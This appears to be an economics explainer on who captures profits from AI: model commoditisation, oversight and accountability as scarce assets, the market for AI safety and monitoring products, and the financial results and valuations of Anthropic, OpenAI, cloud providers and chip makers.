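The argument begins with the claim that competitive models can be trained for much less than expected. Most training data comes from the public internet, and many important methods are also public. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had projected that training a frontier model would cost $5–10 billion by 2025–2026. Grogan adds that better results now come largely from later stages of training, from giving a model more time to reason, and from connecting it to other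 software. For instance, GPT-5 used less computing in its initial training than GPT-4.5.

If anyone can obtain a good model, the scarce assets are the ones that complement it. Grogan names private data, the ability to fit AI into important work, security clearances, and trust earned over years of reliable operation. Cloud companies are also protected because customers have stored huge amounts of data with them and built systems on top of it, and because government security approvals take years to get.

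Grogan's cost comparison is weaker than it looks because the cost of a training run leaves out the research and failed experiments that came before it. GPT-5 shows that one part of the training bill can fall, but Anthropic still spends billions of dollars on research computing. Anthropic's revenue also more than doubled in the quarter after Grogan's paper. Revenue is not profit, but that growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that the era of the big developers is over.

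The closer open models come to the newest model in quality, the less its developer can charge. In the earlier hospital example, the newest model could sell for up to $35 because last year's $5 model did work worth $70 per batch. If the cheap model's work were worth $85, the newest model could sell for no more than $20, its running cost. Above $85, the developer would lose money by serving this hospital. The cheap model can lower the price without winning the contract, because the hospital can threaten to switch to it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes open-weight models as affecting prices mainly through this threat.

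### Customers keep the surplus

The economist Luis Garicano expects much of the value of AI to go to customers. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, he and Saa-Requejo describe developers as caught between customers who can switch instantly and monopoly suppliers. Customers might be willing to pay a great deal for AI, but competition means they do not have to.

The usual comparison is with air travel, which is immensely useful and technically advanced, yet passengers get most of the benefit and airlines make very little money. DeLong (2025), in *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About*, endorses the economics writer Noah Smith's version of this argument, in which AI works and spreads quickly but earns hardly anyone a profit.

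Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect some firms to profit, including some that supply chips and computing power. They cite SemiAnalysis's estimate that AI chips used 9% of the output of one of TSMC's most advanced processes in 2025 and would use 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. NVIDIA and the large cloud companies have reserved capacity for years ahead. TSMC and NVIDIA ration their products instead of raising prices as far as they could, apparently to help the market grow.

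The other side consists of organisations that know how to use AI in their work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo imagine a tax authority that wants to use AI to find fraud. Every decision against a taxpayer needs a legal justification and can go to appeal, so a slightly better model would not help much. The authority mainly needs new procedures and people with the power to change them.

But these organisations keep the gains only while their competitors cannot use AI as well, just as a developer profits from a better model only while its rivals lack one. If all hospitals learned to use AI for billing, competition could force them to pass the savings on to patients and insurers.

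Garicano also allowed for an exception in an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation. He said users would find it hard to switch if an AI system remembered them and they could not take that memory elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to exploit this, and Garicano wants rules that make the data portable.

### Did competition or regulation hold down earlier profits?

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, interprets the history differently in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Kshirsagar argues that railways and electricity companies often had considerable market power but could not use it to take their customers' gains. A railway that carried grain, for example, was paid for transport but received no share of the harvest's value. Regulators limited what these companies could charge. The companies also knew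 little about which customers were making money and faced high barriers to entering those customers' businesses.

Kshirsagar thinks AI lacks these limits. No regulator caps the price of using a model. Cloud companies can see which applications are growing, and Microsoft and Google already sell competing applications. He therefore expects alliances such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic to capture gains that earlier infrastructure owners could not.

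Narayanan and Kapur reply that Bertrand competition is a reason to expect low profits even without price controls. Both explanations are probably partly right. Regulation explains much of the low profits in electricity, where local monopolies had little competition, but less in fibre, where companies built too much capacity and prices collapsed. In AI, the absence of price controls helps a seller only if customers can't buy elsewhere. The alliances have also loosened, since Anthropic now rents computing capacity from several competing companies.

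### If rivals drop out or fall behind

If competition drives prices down to running costs, developers can't recover what they spent on training. They must eventually find other income, merge or close, and the survivors can then raise prices. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash could let dominant firms absorb their rivals, as happened with railways. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the claim that high training costs and user data will naturally leave the market to one firm. Open-weight models offer some protection, because a published model remains available after its developer fails. But someone still has to pay to train new ones, or the free models will gradually become obsolete.

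The commodity view would also be wrong if one developer's models became much better than everyone else's. Egan and colleagues say their conclusion depends on whether this happens, because consumers care about quality and would pay for a better model that rivals could not match. Narayanan and Kapur consider it highly implausible that self-improving AI will produce such a lead, but Anthropic appears to have built its business plan around the possibility.

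A smaller lead over open models might be enough for the frontier developers as a group. One reader of Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, who had co-written a proposal for a European AI laboratory, replied that independent tests showed Chinese open models falling further behind. That could be true even as open models take over most of OpenRouter's traffic, because many tasks do not need a frontier model. Narayanan and Kapur mention a forecast by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that fits both trends. He expects customers doing the most demanding work to pay high prices for products built on frontier models, while everyone else uses open ones. He also expects developers to let their API businesses decline in order to protect those products.

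## The view that oversight becomes the scarce asset

If capable models become cheap and plentiful, the hard part of using AI may be checking its work and finding someone to answer for its mistakes. The profits would then go to whoever can provide that checking and accountability. People who hold this view accept much of the commodity argument but expect customers to keep paying for oversight even once models cost little.

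### Why checking could become the bottleneck

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), presents the broadest version of this view. It compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost of doing the task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, while the cost of verification falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, AI can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

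This would explain why the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code, because a user can judge their output in seconds. An agent that manages a company's purchasing for a month is much harder to judge.

Catalini and colleagues expect profits to move to whatever stays scarce. Their candidates are reliable data on what the right answer was, records that prove where an output came from, and firms willing to insure results. They call this kind of insurance "Liability-as-a-Service", where the seller charges for a guaranteed outcome.

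Human checkers could also become scarcer. People learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer of the senior staff who could supervise AI. But experts who turn their judgement into training data make themselves easier to replace, which would lower the price of checking. The paper is theoretical and does not measure which effect is larger.

Even if oversight is scarce, firms that sell it profit only if customers choose to pay for it. Catalini and colleagues warn that a company may find it rational to use AI without checking its work, because the company keeps the gains while other people bear part of the harm.

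Better models can also reduce demand for oversight. Suppose an undetected error in a batch of hospital bills costs the hospital $500, and a $10 check finds every error. If the model makes an error in 5% of batches, skipping the check costs $25 per batch on average, so the hospital checks. If the error rate falls to 1%, skipping costs $5, and the hospital stops checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds in a formal model that small differences in ability can similarly cause a sharp change in a worker's best choice between doing a task unaided, delegating it with checks and delegating it without them.

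The scarcity argument therefore holds only if the stakes rise as error rates fall. At a 1% error rate, the hospital would start checking again if each error cost more than $1,000.

### Accountability assets

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, explain which kinds of oversight could be worth owning. They distinguish the task value of an AI output, which is the immediate usefulness of a draft, classification or recommendation, from its accountable-use value, which is the ability to rely on that output when someone may later have to justify the decision. A general-purpose model can often supply task value without accountable-use value.

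Accountability assets are complementary assets that let people audit and review an AI output and assign responsibility for it. Examples include evidence trails, review procedures, professional signatures and official records. They are often cospecialised with the AI product, meaning that each is worth more when used with the other. For example, software that gathers audit evidence is more useful when it connects to an audit firm's past reviews and signing procedure, and the software makes those procedures cheaper to run.

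Two properties of a task determine how much these assets matter:

- **Verification cost** is the cost of finding out whether an output is correct, complete and defensible. Anyone can compare an extracted total with the original invoice. Judging a company's accounts takes an expert and a body of evidence.
- **Responsibility transferability** is how far the duty to stand behind an output can move to another party, for example through a warranty or insurance. A lawyer remains responsible for a filed brief even if software has checked every citation perfectly.

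Agents make verification harder because an agent can use different tools and reach different results when given the same request more than once. A reviewer may therefore need a record of how the agent reached its answer as well as the answer.

Hydari and Muzaffar, following Teece, expect accountability assets to matter most for profits when the AI product is easy to imitate. If a dozen models can draft the same audit memo, the firm that can make it acceptable to a regulator has the stronger position.

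### Component, integrated or dual-track

The theory is mainly about specialist AI companies, which sell products for a trade such as accounting or law. Customers can now work through a general-purpose agent that calls the specialist's product in the background. The specialist has to decide how much to hand over to the agent.

| Strategy | When it fits | Example | How the specialist earns money |
|---|---|---|---|
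| Component: any agent can call the product | Checking is cheap and responsibility can move | Extracting data from standard documents | Accuracy, reliability and price, with a high risk of becoming a commodity |
| Integrated: the specialist keeps the evidence, review and approval together | Checking is expensive or responsibility cannot move | An audit opinion | Control of the assets that make the opinion usable |
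| Dual-track: the specialist sells some parts separately and keeps the core | The product combines both kinds of task | Drafting a legal argument and filing it in court | Wide sales of the components and higher prices for the core |

An integrated product can still work with outside agents. An agent might submit documents to an audit system and later collect the signed opinion, as long as the audit system controls what happens in between.

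A specialist can unintentionally lose its accountability assets to the owner of the AI agent its customers use. If customers collect documents, discuss drafts and approve results inside the agent's workspace, the records build up there. The specialist may still be liable for a bad result but no longer hold the evidence it needs to defend itself. The agent's owner also sees which results users reject, and may use this to build a competing product. Open technical standards don't prevent this, because the agent's owner still decides which tools the agent calls. A model developer could therefore control oversight by owning the agent.

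Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate the theory with examples from several trades, which they say are not empirical tests. They also leave open how much different customers would pay for accountability. A bank that expects inspections will probably pay more than a small shop.

### A court filing drafted by an agent

Suppose a company will pay up to $10,000 for a legal brief. Without AI, drafting takes 30 hours of a lawyer's time and review takes five. At a cost of $200 an hour, the law firm spends $7,000, which leaves $3,000 of value to divide.

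When a lawyer uses an agent to prepare a brief, the agent first searches for relevant cases. This search can be a component because a lawyer can look up each case and the search provider can guarantee its coverage. The agent then drafts the argument, which can also be a component because a lawyer will review it. Finally, a lawyer checks the citations, decides whether the argument serves the client, and signs the brief. This last stage has to stay integrated because the lawyer cannot pass the professional duty to the agent.

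The software costs $100. Review now takes eight hours and costs $1,600, because the lawyer did not write the draft. The total cost is $1,700, and the value left to divide has grown to $8,300.

If several models can write the draft, their developers will compete the price down and get little of the $8,300. The same is true of companies that sell citation-checking software. The client still needs a licensed lawyer's signature, so a law firm with no acceptable rivals could charge close to $10,000. But if many licensed firms use agents equally well, they will compete the fee down towards $1,700, and the client will keep most of the gain.

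A firm that signs audit opinions is better placed to profit from AI. It has to gather evidence, judge which errors are large enough to matter, and keep a record that supports its conclusion. Only a few audit firms have the staff and international reach to audit a large listed company. AI could make such a firm's work much cheaper before competition forces it to cut its fees.

### Who would own the asset

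Oversight could therefore become very valuable without making much money for companies that sell monitoring software, because the asset may belong to the professional who signs off or to the customer who has to defend the decision. The result of the three-part test from the first section differs for each possible owner.

| Possible owner | How easily can others copy its position? | How many suppliers would buyers accept? | Can the other layers do without it? |
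|---|---|---|---|
| Professional firm that signs | Many people hold licences, but a reputation takes years to build | Many for routine legal work, few for the audit of a large company | No, where the work needs a professional's signature |
| Customer | Others cannot easily copy its records and internal authority | Only the customer can make its own decisions | No, but it has nobody to sell the asset to |
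| Specialist AI company | Rivals can copy software faster than years of evidence and reviews | Probably several in each trade | Sometimes, if the customer can keep the records itself |
| Monitoring vendor | Fairly easily, unless it has private data on how agents fail | Many, unless an insurer or regulator recognises only a few | Often, unless a contract or rule requires an independent monitor |
| Insurer or certifier | An entrant needs capital, data on losses or a recognised standard | Probably few at first | Yes, unless customers or regulators insist on its approval |
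| Model developer that owns the agent | About as hard to copy as the model and its user base | A few | Customers need some agent, but the developer usually cannot sign for them |

The professional firm is in the best position where few firms can sign off on the work. The monitoring vendor is in a weaker position because its product helps someone else meet a duty. If a law firm can switch monitors and keep its own records, it has little reason to share its profit with either vendor.

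Customers hold a strong asset in their control over how AI is used, but they earn nothing directly from it. In a case Hydari and Muzaffar cite, Walmart uses AI to negotiate with suppliers but keeps control of the negotiating limits and the approval process. Any gain would appear as lower purchasing costs or fewer bad contracts, so sales figures for the oversight industry would not include it.

Ownership of the evidence records also affects who improves them. A monitoring vendor will spend less on improving the records if the customer can take them to a competitor. The customer has more reason to invest but may lack the technical skill. The model developer has the skill, but it benefits more from improving general abilities that it can sell to every industry.

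### Rule debt

Companies that adopt agents may create a need for oversight that they notice only later. Suppose a hospital sends every bill above $5,000 to a human reviewer. One manager is responsible for this limit, and the billing software stores it and records any change. Staff then start using agents and write the same limit into dozens of their own instructions for them.

When the hospital lowers the limit to $3,000, someone has to find and change all those instructions. If they miss one, an agent will keep approving bills under the old rule, and the hospital will remain responsible for the mistakes.

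Hydari and Muzaffar call this burden rule debt. It builds up when decision rules move out of managed systems and into prompts or agent instructions that nobody tracks. The name comes from "technical debt", the future work that programmers create when they take shortcuts in code. To eliminate rule debt, an organisation has to find its rules, assign each one an owner, test them, and reconcile them with official policy.

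Vendors can sell products that address rule debt, such as a register of agent instructions, a history of changes or a log of what agents did. Rule debt could also lead customers to return to integrated products that manage the rules for them. But the problem stays hidden until a policy change, an audit or a failure exposes it, so demand could lag well behind the use of agents. A careful customer could also avoid much of the problem by keeping its own register.

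The nearest product category, AI governance platforms, is still small. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects companies to spend $275 million on these platforms in 2026 and $462 million in 2027.

### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a more direct case for oversight as a business in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). He defines AGI safety products as profitable products that make artificial general intelligence (AGI) meaningfully safer. By AGI he means AI that can do safety research by itself, including projects that would take an expert at least six months.

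Hobbhahn reasons that as AI takes over more of the economy, the people in charge of it will need tools to keep it safe and secure. He compares these tools with IT security, which he estimates is about 5–10% of the IT market. The share for AI could be much lower if making AI systems do what people intend turns out to be easy. It could be much higher if AI becomes very capable and safety is the only thing stopping companies from using it.

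He names several kinds of company that could serve this market:

- Goodfire builds tools for understanding the internal workings of models.
- Irregular tests models' hacking abilities and builds security products.
- Gray Swan attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.
- The AI Underwriting Company writes standards and offers insurance.
- Apollo sells monitoring and control for AI agents that write code.

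An interpretability company needs access to a model's internals, so its main customers may be a handful of developers with a lot of bargaining power. An agent-monitoring company can sell to many more businesses but will face more competitors. An insurer needs enough capital to pay claims.

Hobbhahn has a commercial interest in the argument. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and creating a product team. A month later it introduced a monitoring product called Watcher. In *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), the company tells potential customers that human attention becomes the bottleneck when they run hundreds of agents.

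Hobbhahn thinks the market still has to be created, and he warns that pursuing profit could pull companies away from the severe risks they set out to reduce.

### What the yardstick implies in dollars

The 5–10% range is high for the IT market as a whole. Gartner (2026) forecasts $6.37 trillion in IT spending in 2026. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner also expects $247.5 billion in information security spending, equal to 3.9% of IT spending.

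Surveys of companies' own budgets fit the range better. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports a 2026 benchmark in which security took 5.8% of the IT budget. Avasant's *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* (2025) puts the share at around 7%, up from about 2% a decade earlier. The surveys probably give higher figures because Gartner's total includes spending that doesn't appear in an ordinary company's budget, such as the data centres that cloud companies build.

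The choice of base matters even more for AI. In November, Gartner forecast $4 trillion of AI spending in 2027, 47.5% more than in 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026) gives the full breakdown, including a 2026 total of $2.746 trillion. Applying the shares to three bases gives very different market sizes.

| AI spending in 2026 | Base | At 3.9% | At 5% | At 10% |
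|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI spending | $2,746 billion | $107 billion | $137 billion | $275 billion |
| All except infrastructure | $1,183 billion | $46 billion | $59 billion | $118 billion |
| Generative models, agents and assistants | $58 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.9 billion | $5.8 billion |

The middle row is the most reasonable base for a broad estimate. Gartner (2026) noted in May that technology companies and large cloud providers have driven most AI spending so far. When a cloud company buys a server and rents it to a customer, the total may count both payments, although there is only one AI system to supervise. The bottom row is probably too narrow. Anthropic alone earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so Gartner's full-year figure of $28 billion for generative models must leave out much of what developers sell.

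Actual spending is far below the middle row. Gartner puts the market for securing AI at $2.8 billion in 2026, or about 0.24% of AI spending excluding infrastructure. It expects $4.8 billion in 2027, which would raise the share to about 0.29%. If the share kept growing at that rate, it would take roughly 16 years to reach 5%. Avasant's figures for ordinary IT security also suggest a slow climb, although a serious accident or a new legal requirement could speed it up.

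Gartner's figure covers software and platforms, so it misses audits, insurance and the wages of people who check AI outputs. The same AI forecast separately lists $51 billion for "AI cybersecurity", but most of that money should not count as spending on AI oversight because, as Software Strategies Blog explains, what Gartner calls AI-amplified security is part of ordinary security budgets.

Only part of a $59 billion market would be profit. Competing vendors that kept 10% of sales would earn about $6 billion, while a few vendors that could keep 30% would earn about $18 billion. A monitoring company that uses a frontier model to read every action an agent takes has to pay the model's developer, so some of the money customers spend on oversight would go to the developers whose products they are trying to control.

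### Could the same models do the checking?

Models may become good enough to verify each other's work. Verification costs could then fall along with the cost of everything else AI does, and oversight would not be scarce.

Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two systems may share blind spots. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 5% of filings. A checker that catches 90% of those errors leaves 0.5% of filings wrong. If the checker has learned the same mistakes and catches only 40%, 3% of filings pass the check with a serious error.

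Shared blind spots are a good reason to distrust a model's review of its own work and to pay for an independent check, but that check might not be expensive. A customer could use a checker from a rival developer or test the output against original documents.

The stronger reply is that responsibility cannot be automated. A model has no licence to lose and no money to compensate a client. Robo-advisers, for example, manage investments by algorithm, but Hydari and Muzaffar point out that they remain subject to a registered investment adviser's duties to the client.

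Accepting responsibility can still become a cheap service. Suppose each wrong filing costs $100,000. If 0.5% of filings are wrong, a firm that accepts responsibility expects to lose $500 per filing. If better checking cuts the error rate to 0.05%, the expected loss falls to $50, and firms competing for the work will lower their prices. A firm will still be answerable for every filing, but it may earn very little for taking on that responsibility.

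Taking responsibility for a model's work stays profitable where few firms can do it, either because the rules limit who may sign off on the work or because few firms could survive a rare but very large claim. This advantage could weaken if, as Hydari and Muzaffar expect, certification, warranties and insurance develop and make responsibility easier to transfer. Where the work does not need a licensed professional, a model developer with enough capital could guarantee the results itself. It might also know its model's error rate better than an outside insurer would, and could then collect the profits from accountability too.

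## Whether model developers can hold their margins

Analysts estimate that frontier developers now charge customers far more than it costs to run their models. Training and research use up most or all of the difference. If developers can protect themselves from competition, their margins should widen as they grow. If models are becoming a commodity, margins should shrink once computing capacity stops being scarce.

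The evidence varies in quality. Outside accountants have audited the developers' annual accounts for 2025. The quarterly results for 2026 are unaudited, and some are known only from press reports. Most figures for how profit divides between layers come from analysts' financial models.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's audited revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2025 it spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026 that had fallen to 48 cents, according to prospectus figures reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. An amended prospectus on 2 November added third-quarter figures.

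| 2026, unaudited | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing per dollar of revenue | $0.72 | $0.48 | $0.58 |
| Operating profit or loss | –$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | –$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | –13% | 19% | 15% |

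The revenue and operating results come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and the computing costs come from the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter amounts were calculated by subtraction. The adjusted margins exclude stock-based pay and non-cash charitable donations. They come from *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and Sacra.

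The computing costs include training and research as well as serving customers, so we can't calculate the gross margin from them. After paying for all computing, Anthropic had 52% of its revenue left in the second quarter and 42% in the third. Garfinkle's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing in the first half is higher than this total for all computing, so it probably includes other research costs.

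In June, Rolfes (2026), an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, wrote in *Anthropic* that the third quarter would be the real test of the company's second-quarter profit. Anthropic was paying SpaceX a discounted rate for computing and would owe the full $1.25 billion a month from July. If computing costs rose again relative to revenue, the second-quarter profit would look like a matter of timing. In the third quarter, those costs rose by 10 cents per dollar of revenue.

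Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on two items. It rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts, and it took a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. If the short-term computing cost twice the long-term rate, paying the long-term rate would have saved $2.5 billion and cut the cost of computing to about 43 cents per dollar of revenue, less than in the second quarter. So the weaker margin comes at least partly from a shortage of computing capacity.

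Prices also fell, but Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the quarter, slightly more than the 45% in its preliminary figures. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, which offset a tenth of the extra revenue from higher usage. That was a modest loss, given that rivals were cutting prices to win Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months is a poor measure of its business. Most of the loss is an accounting charge for notes that investors can convert into shares, which became more valuable as Anthropic did. Day-to-day operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same period.

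### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure came to roughly $800 billion in October, and the November amendment raised the total to $895.4 billion. About half, $447.5 billion, is due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The payments run until 2045. The total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

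Anthropic would still owe most of these payments if demand is weaker than expected. The October filing includes seven contracts worth $630 billion in total, 70% of which is non-cancellable (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

If Anthropic spent the whole $69.8 billion on computing over the next year, its revenue would have to rise by more than three-quarters to keep its margin where it is. At the current computing cost of 58 cents per dollar of revenue, it would need about $120 billion in revenue, while its third-quarter sales amount to $68 billion a year. This comparison is rough because some payments cover equipment that Anthropic will use for years, and new contracts could add to the bill.

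That growth is possible for a company that grew by 47% in three months, but it depends on relatively few buyers. Its five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked to the press, show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Roughly $16 billion to $17 billion went to Microsoft, close to half of OpenAI's costs and more than its total revenue.

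The figures for the third quarter of 2026 are unaudited and come from an investor document that The Wall Street Journal described. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the previous quarter, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The loss therefore fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. It excludes a further $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of the document.

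The falling percentage makes the trend look better than it was. OpenAI's revenue rose by about $3.3 billion from the second quarter to the third, but its costs rose by about $4.1 billion. Some of that spending pays for future models, so the higher costs do not prove that OpenAI loses money on its existing customers.

Anthropic's adjusted margin in the same quarter was 15%, while OpenAI's was –109%, even though both companies are at the frontier and many customers treat their models as alternatives. A general account of developers' margins will therefore miss large differences between companies.

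### Counting sales through cloud companies

Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, the developer can record the whole price (gross counting) or only its own share (net counting). Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that Anthropic records the whole price and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. Both methods follow American accounting rules.

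Gross counting makes a company look larger and less profitable than net counting does. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $16, and the developer has $60 of other costs. The developer makes $24 either way, but it reports $100 of revenue and a 24% margin under gross counting, and $84 of revenue and a margin of about 29% under net counting.

The choice of method has a big effect on OpenAI's revenue figures. In September the press reported its annualised revenue, the recent pace of sales projected over a year, as $70 billion. That figure was an attempt to count sales Anthropic's way, and OpenAI's own method gave $50 billion. If the same ratio applied throughout the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue for the quarter would be about $14 billion instead of $10 billion, much closer to Anthropic's $17 billion, but its losses in dollars would not change.

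### Where $100 of developer revenue goes

On 28 August the bank Barclays published a model of how money moves from developers to cloud companies. *AI利润格局*, a summary by 高 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the details. Barclays imagined two developers. Lab A earns about 70% of its revenue from its API and the rest from subscriptions, while Lab B earns 80% from subscriptions.

| For each $100 of developer revenue, modelled | Lab A | Lab B |
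|---|---|---|
| Paid to cloud companies | $35 | $41 |
| Cloud companies' costs | $23.20 | $21.90 |
| Cloud companies' operating profit | $11.80 | $19.10 |
| Developer's adjusted gross margin | 55% | 38% |

Cloud companies earn more from Lab B because it also owes a strategic partner a share of its revenue, an arrangement like OpenAI's with Microsoft. Barclays expects the revenue sharing to end after 2028. Without it, the cloud companies would make the same profit per token from either developer.

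The payments in the table leave out training. Barclays estimates that, with training included, cloud companies' AI revenue equals about 90% of developers' revenue in 2026, down from 153% in 2024, and expects it to fall to 73% in 2028. If cloud companies make a similar margin on training, they earn at least $30 of operating profit for every $100 of developers' revenue. Anthropic made $15 per $100 in the third quarter on the measure most favorable to it, and OpenAI lost $109. For now, more of the profit appears to go to the suppliers of computing than to the developers.

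Barclays expects training costs to fall from about 48% of developers' revenue in 2026 to 30% in 2028. That forecast supports the case that developers can hold their margins, because their revenue would grow faster than the cost of staying at the frontier. It also assumes that their total revenue will grow from $137 billion to $690 billion in two years.

Estimates of the profit on running models are much less certain. Barclays thinks developers keep 50–65% or more of what customers pay after the cost of running the model, up from the mid-teens in 2025. It puts subscriptions at about 70% and direct API sales above 80%. Both figures are above the overall estimate, so they probably describe more recent months. Two months earlier, Rolfes ranked the two products the other way, guessing that large API customers might yield only 15–25% and light subscribers more than 60%.

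### Dividing profit among the layers

Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist who invests in software companies, makes a wider comparison in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (2026). He converts each layer's prices into dollars per watt of computing power per year. Electricity costs $0.80, a data centre with power rents for about $2, a specialist cloud company (a "neocloud") charges $9 for the chips in the data centre, and a company that runs models charges $15. Each layer's gross profit is the difference between its price and the price of the layer below.

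The last price is what an application company charges its own customers. Tunguz sets it at $25 by assuming that applications have a 40% gross margin. The application layer then takes $10 of the $25, or 40% of all gross profit. This share follows directly from the assumed margin, so other assumptions give very different results.

| Layer | Share if application margin is 20% | Tunguz's case, 40% | Share if application margin is 60% | 40% case after neocloud depreciation |
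|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 4% | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| Data centre | 6% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| Neocloud | 37% | 28% | 19% | 12% |
| Running models | 32% | 24% | 16% | 29% |
| Applications | 20% | 40% | 60% | 49% |

The last column also corrects for how Tunguz measures the neocloud's profit. As he says, he measures it before depreciation (each year's share of what the equipment cost), which leaves out the cost of the chips. CoreWeave, the neocloud that supplies most of his figures, had revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted profit before depreciation, interest and tax was 62% of revenue. Depreciation was $1.89 billion, and the operating margin was 6%. After interest and other costs, the company lost $709 million.

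CoreWeave's results also cast doubt on how widely Barclays' cloud margins of 34–47% apply. CoreWeave is expanding fast with borrowed money, and many of its contracts predate the recent rise in prices. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are in a stronger position, but CoreWeave's results show that owning scarce computers doesn't guarantee a large profit.

Much of CoreWeave's depreciation reflects money that went to chip makers, a layer missing from Tunguz's list. In the quarter to October 2025, NVIDIA reported a gross margin of about 73% and an operating profit of $36 billion on revenue of $57 billion, an operating margin of 63%. These unaudited results are a year older than the others here, but the operating margin is far above any that a model developer has reported. On this evidence, the commodity view is right that profits can move to other layers, but so far they have moved more clearly to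 chips than to applications.

Tunguz's 24% for running models doesn't describe OpenAI or Anthropic either. It comes from a financial model of a company that serves an existing AI system, and it leaves out the cost of training the next one.

### What investors are assuming

Investors value developers far more highly than current profits could justify. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November, which valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The shares closed just above $97 on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

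A share price records what buyers expect and cannot show that they are right. Peterson works backwards from earlier valuations, $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic, to find the revenue that would justify them. The calculation sets the value of the business equal to all its future cash, with later cash counting for less:

```
λP = Σ [ R(t) · m(t) / (1 + r)^t ]  +  q · R(T) · m(T) · (1 + g) / [ (r − g) · (1 + r)^T ]

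The sum runs from t = 1 to T, and R(t) = R(0) · (R(T) / R(0))^(t/T)
```

- **P** is the price investors put on the company, and **λ** is the share of it that the operating business has to justify (1 in the main calculation).
- **R(0)** is annual revenue at the start, $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic. **R(T)** is revenue in the final year, which Peterson solves for. **T** is ten years.
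- **m(t)** is the cash margin in year t, meaning the share of revenue left after operating costs, taxes and investment. It rises in a straight line from –10% to 25%.
- **r** is the discount rate, the yearly return investors demand, at 15%. **g** is growth after year ten, at 2%.
- **q** scales the value of everything after year ten, and is normally 1.

The first part of the formula adds up the cash from the first ten years, and the second part values everything afterwards.

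| Case, modelled | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: 15% discount rate, 25% final margin | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| Only the discount rate changes, to 10% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| Only the final margin changes, to 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| Favourable: both change | $347 billion | $386 billion |

Even in the favourable case, OpenAI's revenue must grow by 31% a year for a decade and Anthropic's by 23%. In the reference case, the rates are 49% and 41%. If the world spent a hypothetical $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, the two companies together would need about 15% of it in the favourable case and 56% in the reference case.

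About three-quarters of the value in the reference case comes from after year ten. For OpenAI, 25% of $1.32 trillion is $330 billion of cash. Increasing that by 2% for growth and dividing by 13%, the discount rate minus the growth rate, gives about $2.6 trillion for all the later years. Discounted over ten years at 15% a year, that is worth about $640 billion today, or 75% of the $852 billion price.

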